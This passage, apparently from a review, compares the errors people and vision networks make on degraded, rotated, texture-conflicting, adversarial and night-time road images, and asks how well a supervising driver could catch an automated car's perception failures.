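They applied this to the human data from the 2021 study, and a statistical model sorted the scores into four groups. Pictures in the first group were about as easy as clear ones, and those in the last were so degraded that people could only guess. The researchers left out the last group because observers who are guessing have no pattern of errors to compare. They then compared people with 31 networks from three families in a mild and a severe range. Convolutional networks scan a picture with small filters, vision transformers divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another, and vision-language models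 learn from pictures paired with text.

Besides kappa, Xu and colleagues measured whether two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the value for pairs of people. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers when images were mildly degraded, but less so when they were severely degraded. None of the networks agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

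The change in ranking suggests that overlap measured in light haze may not predict overlap in thick fog. Low overlap in the severe range would not necessarily make a driver's job easier, however. Under strong blur and noise, kappa between people and convolutional networks fell almost to 0. These networks did badly on blurred pictures, so the low kappa may mostly reflect how often they failed, and a driver supervising one would have many errors to catch.

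People also agreed less with one another as the pictures got worse. They tended to fail on the same pictures when the degradation was mild, probably because those pictures were already ambiguous, but their errors depended more on the individual when it was severe. Only four people saw each condition, and there were few conditions in the severe range, so the results there are less certain. The researchers also could not tell whether the differences between network families come from their design or their training.

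### What a second observer is worth

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, measured how many of a network's errors a second observer could correct. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and three sets of labels from online workers. The workers labelled about 82% of the pictures correctly. Thirteen classifiers trained on these imperfect labels were all more accurate than the workers, scoring between 84.5% and 90.0%.

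The researchers then measured how often at least one member of a pair was right, which is the best that any method of combining two answers could achieve. The first three columns of the table give their results for a network with 85.0% accuracy. The last two columns come from applying the theory section's formula for joint misses to those results, with wrong labels in place of missed obstacles.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | At least one is right | Share of the network's errors that the partner gets right | Kappa |
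|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 95.8% | 72% | about 0.1 |
| Majority vote of three people | 91.0% | 97.1% | 81% | about 0.1 |
| Best other network | 90.0% | 92.3% | 49% | about 0.6 |

The single person was the least accurate partner in the table but corrected far more of the network's errors than the other network did. Networks made similar mistakes even when they had learned from different people's labels or had different internal designs. These results are a reason to doubt that a second network using the same camera could replace an attentive driver.

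Liu and colleagues also sorted the pictures by difficulty. Pictures that were hard for networks were only slightly harder for people than the rest, and people outperformed the networks where the networks had low confidence. But both people and networks did worse on pictures that people took longer over or disagreed about more. A person is therefore a good check on a network's errors, more so than a network is on a person's.

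Some of this independence may arise because online workers sometimes click carelessly. Careless errors fall on easy and hard pictures alike, which would reduce the overlap with a network's errors. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold for other collections of pictures.

A practical method also needs a rule for choosing between the two answers. Liu and colleagues used the person's answer when the network's confidence was 0.6 or lower, and the network's answer otherwise. With one person as partner, the 85.0% network's accuracy rose to about 90%, a little under half of the possible gain. The best network's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.7%.

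This rule suits office work better than driving. The person had already labelled every picture, and the network's low confidence showed when to use that label. In a car, the machine can miss something without producing a warning (a silent miss), so the supervising driver has to be watching before it happens.

### Where accuracy has caught up

Noise and blur are no longer a fair test of the newest networks, because the web pictures they train on already contain plenty of both. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur in web pictures. For example, they rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures, covered them with geometric shapes or small image patches ("stickers"), and made neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker. They tested 58 networks and the chatbot models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro against 19 people, who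 had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The table shows accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
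| Light and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Across all six, the best network averaged 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and GPT-4o 54.1%. The old finding that people cope much better than networks with unfamiliar distortions no longer holds for these networks. But some of the networks' success probably comes from the background, because some still named the object correctly when full-strength stickers hid about 92% of it.

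Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, also found that models describing scenes misidentified objects less often as the decade went on. In one recent error, a Gemini model described a lamp as a second gun.

People still do much better than models on some tasks that require more than naming a clearly visible object. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. On one family of images the best model scored 88% and people 71%, but on another people scored 89% and the best model 18%. When three current models answered the same 60 questions as two of the human participants, the models scored between 18% and 30% and the two people averaged 67%. The human samples are small, but the differences are large.

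The gap is even wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks require repeated looking, such as counting the faces inside a boundary. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models from mid-2026, scored 10.6%. The exam doesn't test object recognition, but a driver also has to keep looking around a scene, and a high score on single pictures doesn't guarantee that ability.

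### Where errors still differ

More accurate networks have not generally made human-like errors. In Li and colleagues' experiment, kappa between people and networks ranged from 0 to about 0.4, much as it had for older networks. People saw each picture for two and a half seconds, so short viewing times can't be the only reason for the low values in earlier work.

The lowest of these values are hard to interpret. On the light and dark squares, the best network was right 98.6% of the time and the average person 53.1%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa can't exceed about 0.03, even if the person misses every picture the network misses. Each picture also had only one human response, so agreement between people couldn't be measured for comparison.

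Some of the difference comes from fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures from the 2021 study before giving them to a CLIP network, then compared its answers with people's answers to the original pictures. Blurring raised the network's kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37. They report that this halves the gap to the agreement between people, which would put that agreement at roughly 0.45. Their explanation is that people can't use much fine detail in a fifth of a second, and the blur removes roughly that detail. A carmaker would have little reason to copy the method, because it would discard detail that the camera has recorded and make the car's errors more like the driver's.

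Recent networks look more human-like on other measures. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, vision transformers and a vision-language model called CoCa matched or exceeded human accuracy, and their patterns of performance were closer to people's than those of older networks. CoCa reproduced the most common pattern among individual participants. But these patterns only show which conditions are harder than others, so two observers can both do worse on blurred pictures than on clear ones and still fail on different blurred pictures.

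The newest evidence on individual pictures is *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026). It tested 45 models, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 80 silhouettes of objects without colour, texture or inner detail, and compared the results with published answers from ten people. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. For 30 of those 34, kappa with people was lower than the kappa between people, typically about 78% of that value. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, equalled or exceeded the kappa between people.

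With only 80 silhouettes, these estimates are imprecise. Silhouettes also remove texture, one of the cues that networks and people may use differently. But if the result holds in larger tests, a network can be more accurate than people and still fail on the pictures that people find hard. A driver would be less likely to catch that network's errors than those of an equally accurate network whose errors are less like people's.

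## Laboratory comparisons: which images defeat one and not the other

To find out what the failed images have in common, which kappa does not measure, experimenters change one property of a picture at a time, such as an object's surface or the angle of view, and check whether human or machine accuracy falls. These results are easier to apply to driving than a kappa of 0.2, because a driver who expects the car to have trouble with overturned vehicles can at least look out for them.

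### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. Among their answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 95.9% matched the outline. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other convolutional networks.

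The preference for texture came largely from training. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer indicated its category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. This network classified objects by outline 81% of the time. Basing an object detector on a version trained on both original and repainted pictures raised the detector's score on a standard test from 70.7 to 75.1 out of 100.

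Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the original test was unfair to networks. The elephant skin also carried colour and bits of outline, and it filled the background as well as the cat, so the image contained more evidence for the elephant. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

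Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a grid of nine pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. With 36 smaller pieces, which also breaks up the shapes of individual parts, it kept only 28%, while the 20 human participants kept 76%. Training the same network with a modern recipe raised this from 28% to 62%.

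The two studies measure different things, since a network may follow the surface when surface and outline conflict but still recognise an object whose surface is smooth. Outright conflicts are unusual on the road, although a van covered in a printed landscape comes close, so the second study is probably the better guide to everyday driving. The preference for surface persisted in 2025. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that children aged four to six go by shape 88% of the time, and that the vision transformers and vision-language models it tested fell short of human levels. A ResNet-50 reached them after training modelled on the development of human vision.

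### The arrangement of parts

A network that relies on small local shapes may be little affected by how they fit together. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested this with silhouettes. When they scrambled a silhouette but kept its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they roughened the outline but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

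Nicholas Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with figures they called Frankensteins, objects taken apart and put back together wrongly. According to York University's *Research*, these figures confused people but not networks, and changes intended to make the networks more brain-like did not help. Elder gives the example of traffic, where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians hide parts of one another, so a driver's eye receives disconnected fragments that the brain has to group correctly. A system that registers only the fragments could misjudge the danger to a cyclist.

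*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* describes a test in which people and networks tried to identify objects from broken outlines, with 12 possible answers. People were right between about 20% and 80% of the time, depending on how broken the outline was, while most of the networks did slightly better than guessing. Both were perfect on the original colour photographs, so a test on ordinary pictures would not have shown the difference.

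Newer networks vary much more. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses pairs of pictures, each pair made by an image generator from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scored a point only if it named both correctly, which it could not do from the pieces alone. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

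Of the 86 networks tested, the best did nearly as well as people. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two vision transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the one with 76.4% accuracy there scored 23.6%, while the one with 75.0%, which had learned from pictures paired with text, scored 77.8%. The high scorers also tended to rely more on the object than on its background, and to cope better with noise.

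To find out how a high-scoring network detected the arrangement of an image's parts, Doshi and colleagues restricted which pieces of the image could exchange information inside the network. Blocking exchange between distant pieces, especially in the middle stages of processing, ruined its performance, while blocking exchange between neighbouring pieces had little effect. Some neural networks are therefore sensitive to arrangement, but ordinary accuracy figures don't show which ones.

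*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that the newest vision-language models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed that part from the picture.

### Unusual poses

For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues rendered 51 objects without a background, upright and rotated. Observers chose between two names for each object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. All 24 then repeated the task without a time limit.

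| Observer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five image networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Ollikka and colleagues put the networks at a disadvantage by deliberately including poses that EfficientNet, a network outside the comparison, got wrong. On these, the five image networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. Even on the rotated objects that EfficientNet got right, they averaged only 80.0%, while people were almost perfect. EfficientNet's mistakes therefore predicted the other networks' mistakes well but people's poorly.

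When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the image networks but made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could distinguish them by surface pattern.

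Without a time limit, people took two seconds on average, although they had already seen each picture once. The driver in the motorway example had only slightly longer to start braking. A driver who is looking ahead can probably work out in that time that the strange shape in the lane is a lorry on its side. One who looks up at the last moment may recognise it little better than the weaker networks would.

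How much a supervising driver helps with overturned objects depends on the car's recognition system. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already close to human accuracy on them in 2024, so current models may not fail on such objects, but a car's detector may not perform as well as a large vision-language model.

### Objects of the wrong size

People are more likely than deep neural networks to miss objects of an unexpected size. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) gave 60 people one second to find a named object in a computer-generated scene, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. In some scenes the object was three to four times its normal size. Among objects that were easy to identify on their own, people missed 16% at normal size and 29% at giant size.

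When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, people found it almost every time, so poor eyesight doesn't explain why they missed giant objects. They also missed 24% of the giant objects they looked at directly, compared with 12% of the normal-sized ones. They missed fewer giant objects towards the end of the session, as they got used to them.

The researchers also ran three detectors on some of the same scenes and on similar ones. The detectors' confidence did not fall when the object was too large. But on real photographs, one of them gave a 50% probability that a computer keyboard was a mobile phone, even though the keyboard was five times the size of the hand next to it. People rarely made such mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people use expected size to dismiss lookalikes quickly, and that this occasionally makes them miss an object.

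Setting a braking threshold involves the same trade-off. On the road, a detector that ignores size might report a person printed on a billboard as a pedestrian, where a driver would not. The human misses are harder to apply to driving. Participants were searching for one named object, whereas drivers watch for anything in their way and rarely see objects at four times their normal size.

Some newer models do rely on typical sizes, and can do so too rigidly. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested vision-language models on spatial questions and gives the example of a model that judged a very small aeroplane to be larger than the person next to it. This task was a size comparison rather than a search, but the result means that the 2017 contrast between people and machines may no longer hold.

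### Misleading backgrounds

If a type of object nearly always appears in the same surroundings, a network can learn the surroundings instead of the object. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* suggests this as one reason why two networks of the 2010s were less accurate than humans at detecting people and cars in real scenes. The networks were 82–88% accurate for people and 77–84% for cars, while humans were 93% accurate even under time pressure. Humans often watch an object move across a fixed background or leave the scene, which helps them learn the object separately from its background.

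Background effects are one of the more likely reasons for a network and a driver both missing an object. Earlier work cited by Eckstein and colleagues found that people miss more objects, or take longer to find them, when the objects are in unlikely places. Both the network and the driver could therefore have trouble detecting a pedestrian on a motorway, although the driver might only take slightly longer to do so.

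The newest models make few such errors on ordinary scenes, but they don't always rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each picture at a time and measured how much the description changed. When the whole scene was visible, models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 wrote descriptions as good as the best human ones. The only errors the study still found to any extent were occasional differences from people in which regions mattered. A network can therefore give the right answer while relying on a different region than a person would, and the difference will show only when something hides or changes that region.

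### Natural adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered or selected so that a network misclassifies it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by selecting 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 categories.

The researchers started with photographs that users of the websites iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. If either version got a single crop right, or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence, the researchers discarded the photograph. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then picked clear pictures of single objects by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 80.

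Many of the remaining errors look absurd to a person. A network labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although there was no pumpkin in the picture. It mistook a dragonfly for a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Wooden backgrounds led it to answer "nail", and it labelled photographs of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, some 90 points below its usual accuracy. Another network had already misclassified every photograph in the collection, so this score doesn't measure how often DenseNet-121 would fail in normal use. But DenseNet-121 played no part in selecting the photographs, so its low score shows that two networks with different designs can share nearly all of a set of unusual mistakes.

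Newer models classify most of the images in this collection correctly. OpenAI's CLIP scored about 77% in 2021, and Google's CoCa about 90% in 2022. The 2% figure is therefore out of date, although anyone could repeat the selection with a current network and collect a new set of images that it misclassifies.

The procedure also exaggerates how useful a human supervisor would be, because picking clear pictures by hand removes photographs that both people and networks fail to recognize.

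### Deliberate alterations, and people who are swayed by them

Small, deliberate changes to an image of an elephant can make a network label it a clock, while a person still sees an elephant with some visual noise. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others, and some still work after the image is printed and photographed. In an interview published as Kellman Lab's *Challenges for AI visual recognition*, the psychologist Philip Kellman worries that even ordinary graffiti could stop a car from recognising a stop sign, though this is his opinion and not a test result.

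Pictures altered to fool networks can also mislead people who see them only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed altered pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Because any change might make a picture harder to recognise, the researchers also showed pictures in which only the alteration was turned upside down. The flipped alteration had almost no effect on networks.

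Of the 35 people who did the cat and dog task, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. The alterations also influenced which mistake people made. When the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and people could answer only "cat" or "dog", they chose the category the alteration was meant to suggest more than half the time. With unlimited time, the alterations generally did not change what people saw.

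*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in brief viewing, the altered pictures raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down controls (95% confidence interval). Each task had exactly as many participants as in the 2018 experiment, so this is probably a new analysis of the same data and not independent confirmation. In a cat and dog task without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% for altered pictures and 8.9% for controls. The researchers accept that the alterations may simply have hidden useful details.

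Their larger experiments, with nearly 1,200 participants in total, avoided this problem. People saw two almost identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. If they were guessing, they would choose the altered version half the time. They chose it about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than that in one experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect was reliable and grew with the strength of the alteration.

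This effect is small for a supervising driver. Participants who picked the more cat-like of two pictures could still see what the picture showed, but the alterations in the 2018 study changed the answers of two networks not used to design them between 57% and 89% of the time. Such alterations would therefore mostly cause errors that a driver could catch, though a driver who only glances at the road would be somewhat more likely to make the same error.

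### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has objected to drawing deep conclusions from comparisons like these. As Veerabadran and colleagues summarise his argument, a difference in performance (what people and machines do on a test) need not reflect a difference in competence (what they know or are capable of). People and machines work under different constraints. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze and can attend to only a few things at once. Networks typically learn from still photographs, while people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world.

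Several of the experiments above illustrate the problem. After 40 milliseconds, people seemed no better than networks at recognising rotated objects, but with more time they were almost perfect. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that networks do badly on pictures very different from those they were trained on, so a low score on silhouettes need not mean that a network cannot use shape. Elsayed and colleagues tried to make the conditions more equal by limiting people's viewing time and blurring the networks' input as the eye does.

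Firestone's objection matters a great deal for theories of vision, but less for road safety. If a car misses an overturned lorry, the crash is the same whether its network lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it. Safety depends on performance under the constraints of driving. Those constraints include blurred vision at the edge of the driver's gaze but not a mask after 40 milliseconds, so a difference that depends on the mask may not carry over to the road.

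The cause of a failure still matters for predicting the next one. Training on repainted pictures made networks choose shape over texture far more often, but most of their other failures remained, which suggests that texture preference was not the main problem. Doshi and colleagues found that such training brought little or no improvement on their rearranged pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 1.3% to 2.1%. If a car misses objects because its camera has poor resolution, the misses will occur mainly at long range and a better camera will reduce them. If the network has learned the background instead of the object, a better camera will not help, and the misses will recur wherever the object turns up in a new setting.

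Most of the road examples in the table below are only analogies.

| Image property | Who fails | Closest road example | How current the machine result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface conflicts with shape | Networks far more than people | Van covered in a printed landscape | First shown in 2018; still present in models tested in 2025, but disputed as a measure of what networks depend on |
| Parts rearranged or broken up | Many networks; people also struggle with badly broken outlines | Cyclist partly hidden by parked cars | 2025; the best networks come close to people on rearranged parts |
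| Unusual pose | Most networks, and people at a glance | Lorry lying on its side | 2024; one model was already close to people |
| Unexpected size | People miss giant objects; detectors accept lookalikes of the wrong size | Person printed on a billboard | 2017 detectors; some 2026 models rely too much on typical sizes |
| Misleading background | Networks, and to some extent people | Pedestrian on a motorway | Detection figures from 2010s networks; in 2026, leading models still sometimes relied on different regions from people |
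| Photographs selected because a network failed | Networks similar to the one used for selection | Rare scenes missing from the training data | The 2% score dates from 2019; a leading model reached about 90% in 2022 |
| Deliberate alteration | Networks often, people slightly | Defaced stop sign | 2018 and 2023, mostly with older convolutional networks |

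## Tests on road scenes: detectors, sensors and drivers' eyes

Objects are in some ways harder to recognize in road footage than in laboratory photographs, because one image can contain dozens of them, most distant or partly hidden. But a car sees the same object many times as it approaches, may carry sensors that work in the dark, and can avoid an object without knowing what it is.

### From single photographs to traffic

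Laboratory photographs usually show one large object, whereas many objects on the road cover only a few pixels. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) examined 148 pedestrians that a leading detector of the time had missed in dashcam images from Los Angeles. Many were small or partly hidden. The researchers suspected that blur or poor contrast made the small ones difficult to detect, but neither was clearly linked to the detector's scores, so they concluded that the small pedestrians had too few pixels. The kappa values in the laboratory section came mostly from large objects with added noise or blur, so they may not apply to distant pedestrians.

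The detector in *Too Far to See?* (2017) missed 1.9% of near pedestrians and 41.9% of far ones in the same collection of images, averaged over a range of thresholds. With better cameras, the problem starts at a greater distance but does not disappear. A traffic sign 200 metres away can cover as little as 10 by 10 pixels (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*).

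Detectors also miss more people when something hides part of the body. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that they missed the most people when the lower body was hidden, as happens when someone stands behind a parked car. They were also more likely to miss people whose legs were together, which is how people often stand while waiting to cross.

Video gives a detector more chances to find an object, but these chances are not independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides them in the next. More images also produce more false alarms. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested hazard screening based on CLIP and scored it on whole clips. Nearly every clip with a hazard set off at least one alert, but two versions of the system also raised alerts on 66% of ordinary clips. A stricter version, which required two kinds of evidence to agree, cut this to 30%. Road debris was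 among the hazards that the screening located least accurately.

A planner often doesn't need an object to be identified. Buerkle and colleagues designed a lidar monitor that checks only whether the car could drive over or under whatever is ahead. It estimates the height of the road surface and treats anything that rises well above it, but is too low to drive under, as an obstacle. This part of the monitor could detect a mattress or an overturned trailer without being trained on either. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) proposes testing the planner with hypothetical objects, so that the car can prioritize the places where a real object would change its decision.

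### Detectors in darkness and bad weather

Detectors generally lose more accuracy in darkness than in bad weather. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold brought night-time misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In a smaller set of images with fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, keeping misses to 20% led to only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

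A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. A car that changes its threshold with the weather has to recognise the weather first, and the researchers' attempts to identify fog from the camera image alone did not work well. They now propose that the designer choose how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If the answer is ten, the detector keeps any report with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being real, the same cut-off as in the collision-warning example in the theory section.

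Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. A standard score that reflects both misses and false reports fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain and 16% to 24% in snow. The table gives error rates for two of the detectors. A false report is a detection that matches no real object, including one whose box is in the wrong place.

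| Detector and object | Missed on clear days | Missed at night | Share of reports that were false on clear days | Share of reports that were false at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, people | 45% | 64% | 25% | 26% |
| YOLO11m, cars | 24% | 40% | 15% | 31% |
| Faster R-CNN, people | 41% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 19% | 32% | 52% | 82% |

At night YOLO11m missed many more people, but when it did report a person, it was about as likely to be right as by day. Its confidence scores also closely matched its accuracy in every condition. However, a detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports, so a car that monitors its own confidence could go from day to night without any sign that it was missing more people.

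The miss rates are high partly because they include every labelled object, however distant. The clear daytime images came from a different collection than the others, so different roads and cameras may explain some of the loss. Mahin and colleagues conclude that bad conditions especially affect the detection of buses, but their night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Taylor and colleagues compared day and night within one collection, so the increase they found is easier to attribute to darkness.

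In Mahin and colleagues' test, fog lowered the overall score by only 3% at most, although the score for detecting people fell by roughly 10%. Taylor and colleagues found a clearer loss. Fog ranges from a light haze to near-zero visibility, so neither result necessarily holds on a particular foggy road.

Earlier detectors also did much worse at night. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), eight pedestrian detectors missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33% of men and 37% of women at night. They also missed children more often than adults.

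### People and detectors on the same road images

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well people detect pedestrians. Two annotators marked pedestrians in the test images, which they saw in random order and without the rest of the video. When the best detectors of the time found about 95% of pedestrians, they made ten times as many errors as the annotators.

Seven years later, *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) reported the first detector to match this human result. In daytime images, it missed 0.87% of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, compared with 0.88% for people. When more of the body was hidden, a version of the same detector missed 19.5%. When trained only on images from German cities, it missed 11.7% of the easier pedestrians in the Los Angeles images. Human-level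 accuracy therefore depended on training with images from similar roads.

Nearly equal averages don't show whether the people and the detector missed the same pedestrians. The human result also comes from still images, without the motion that helps a driver notice a pedestrian or the time pressure that makes noticing one harder.

Beti, Herghelegiu and Caruntu (2026), in *CoSafe*, compared a detector with a person frame by frame, but only on one pedestrian and two seconds of video. Two cars drove one behind the other, and a pedestrian crossed the road ahead while partly hidden from the second car. One of the researchers judged how visible the pedestrian was in each of the second car's 60 frames. The detector made no false reports (a precision of 1.00), but it missed the pedestrian in 25 of the 28 frames that the researcher judged clear.

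That miss rate exaggerates the detector's weakness. The clip ends soon after the detector first registers the pedestrian, so it leaves out later frames in which the detector would probably have done better. The researchers also chose the smallest version of YOLOv8 and did not train it on dashcam footage. The delay is more informative. The detector found the pedestrian about 0.66 seconds after the researcher could see them clearly. At its speed of about 25 km/h, the car travelled less than 5 metres in that time, but at 108 km/h it would have travelled about 20 metres. The delay may overstate a driver's advantage, because the researcher could inspect each frame and a driver could not.

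Drivers can also use indirect clues, such as the reflected glow of headlights before a car comes into view. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) describes an earlier study in which drivers noticed oncoming cars at night an average of 1.7 seconds before a camera system did. Such systems searched for visible headlamps and rear lights. A network later learned to detect the reflections to some extent, so this advantage may not last.

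Two recent studies compare people with vision-language models on driving scenes. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that the best models are competitive with people on basic perception tasks, but it also reports a gap of 18.2%. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) asked 20 licensed drivers and ten models the same questions about 20 five-second dashcam clips from Lima and New York. Drivers from the two cities answered similarly, but the models' answers differed from theirs. The researchers chose the clips on which the models disagreed most with one another, so the differences might be smaller in ordinary traffic. The questions, on matters such as clutter and right of way, did not test whether drivers or models had missed an object.

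None of these comparisons shows how often a detector and an attentive driver both miss the same hazard in moving traffic. To measure this, researchers would have to ask drivers to respond to hazards in road video and run a detector on the same video. The video would need enough hazards for both to miss some of the same ones.

### The limits of drivers' eyes

A supervising driver can watch the road carefully and still see an obstacle too late. People need more contrast to see an object in dim light, and a person in dark clothes may contrast very little with an unlit road. Dipped headlights usually reveal such a person at well under 100 metres. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop.

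Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights makes this worse, because the light scatters inside the eye and reduces the contrast of the scene. The eye then needs time to recover. Fog scatters light before it reaches the eye, so distant objects fade into the background.

Human vision is sharp across only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Away from the centre of gaze, a driver may notice that something moved without recognising it. A camera can record the whole scene in detail at once, which gives the machine an advantage when a cyclist approaches from the side while the driver checks a mirror.

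Drivers can look directly at an object and still not notice it. In a search experiment by Eckstein and colleagues, people missed some objects they had looked at, and Song and Wolfe found that drivers missed more hazards when hazards were rare. Similarly, a driver at a junction may look towards a motorcycle and pull out in front of it because they expected only cars. This can happen even without the lapses of attention studied in simulator experiments.

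### Where the weaknesses overlap

The table combines the detector tests with these limits of human vision. Its last column is an inference, because the tests measured detectors and people separately or on very few examples.

| Condition | Camera-based detector | Driver watching the road | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on an unlit road | Misses far more people than by day | May see the person too late to stop | More joint misses |
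| Low sun or oncoming headlights | Loses detail in over-bright parts of the image | Loses contrast and needs time to recover | More joint misses when both face the light |
| Fog | Little loss in one test, a clearer loss in another | Sees less far | More joint misses, especially in dense fog |
| Pedestrian behind a parked car by day | Often misses people whose lower body is hidden | Can often recognise a head and shoulders | Driver can catch the miss |
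| Oncoming car still out of sight at night | Older systems wait for visible lamps | Can notice the glow of headlights | Driver can react first |
| Cyclist at the edge of the driver's view | Can register the cyclist if the camera covers that area | May not recognise the cyclist | Machine can react first |
| Unfamiliar object in the lane by day | May have no category for the object | Can usually see that something is in the way | Driver can catch the miss |

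Darkness, glare and fog are the most worrying conditions because cameras and eyes both depend on contrast in the light that reaches them. A camera may still do better than an eye, for example by combining short and long exposures to cope with glare. But if both get worse in the same conditions, they will more often miss the same object, even if their errors are otherwise independent, as in the theory section's fog example.

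### What lidar and radar add

Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they don't need daylight. Lidar also measures distance directly, while a single camera image needs other clues to distance because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Radar's radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does, and radar can also measure how fast an object is approaching.

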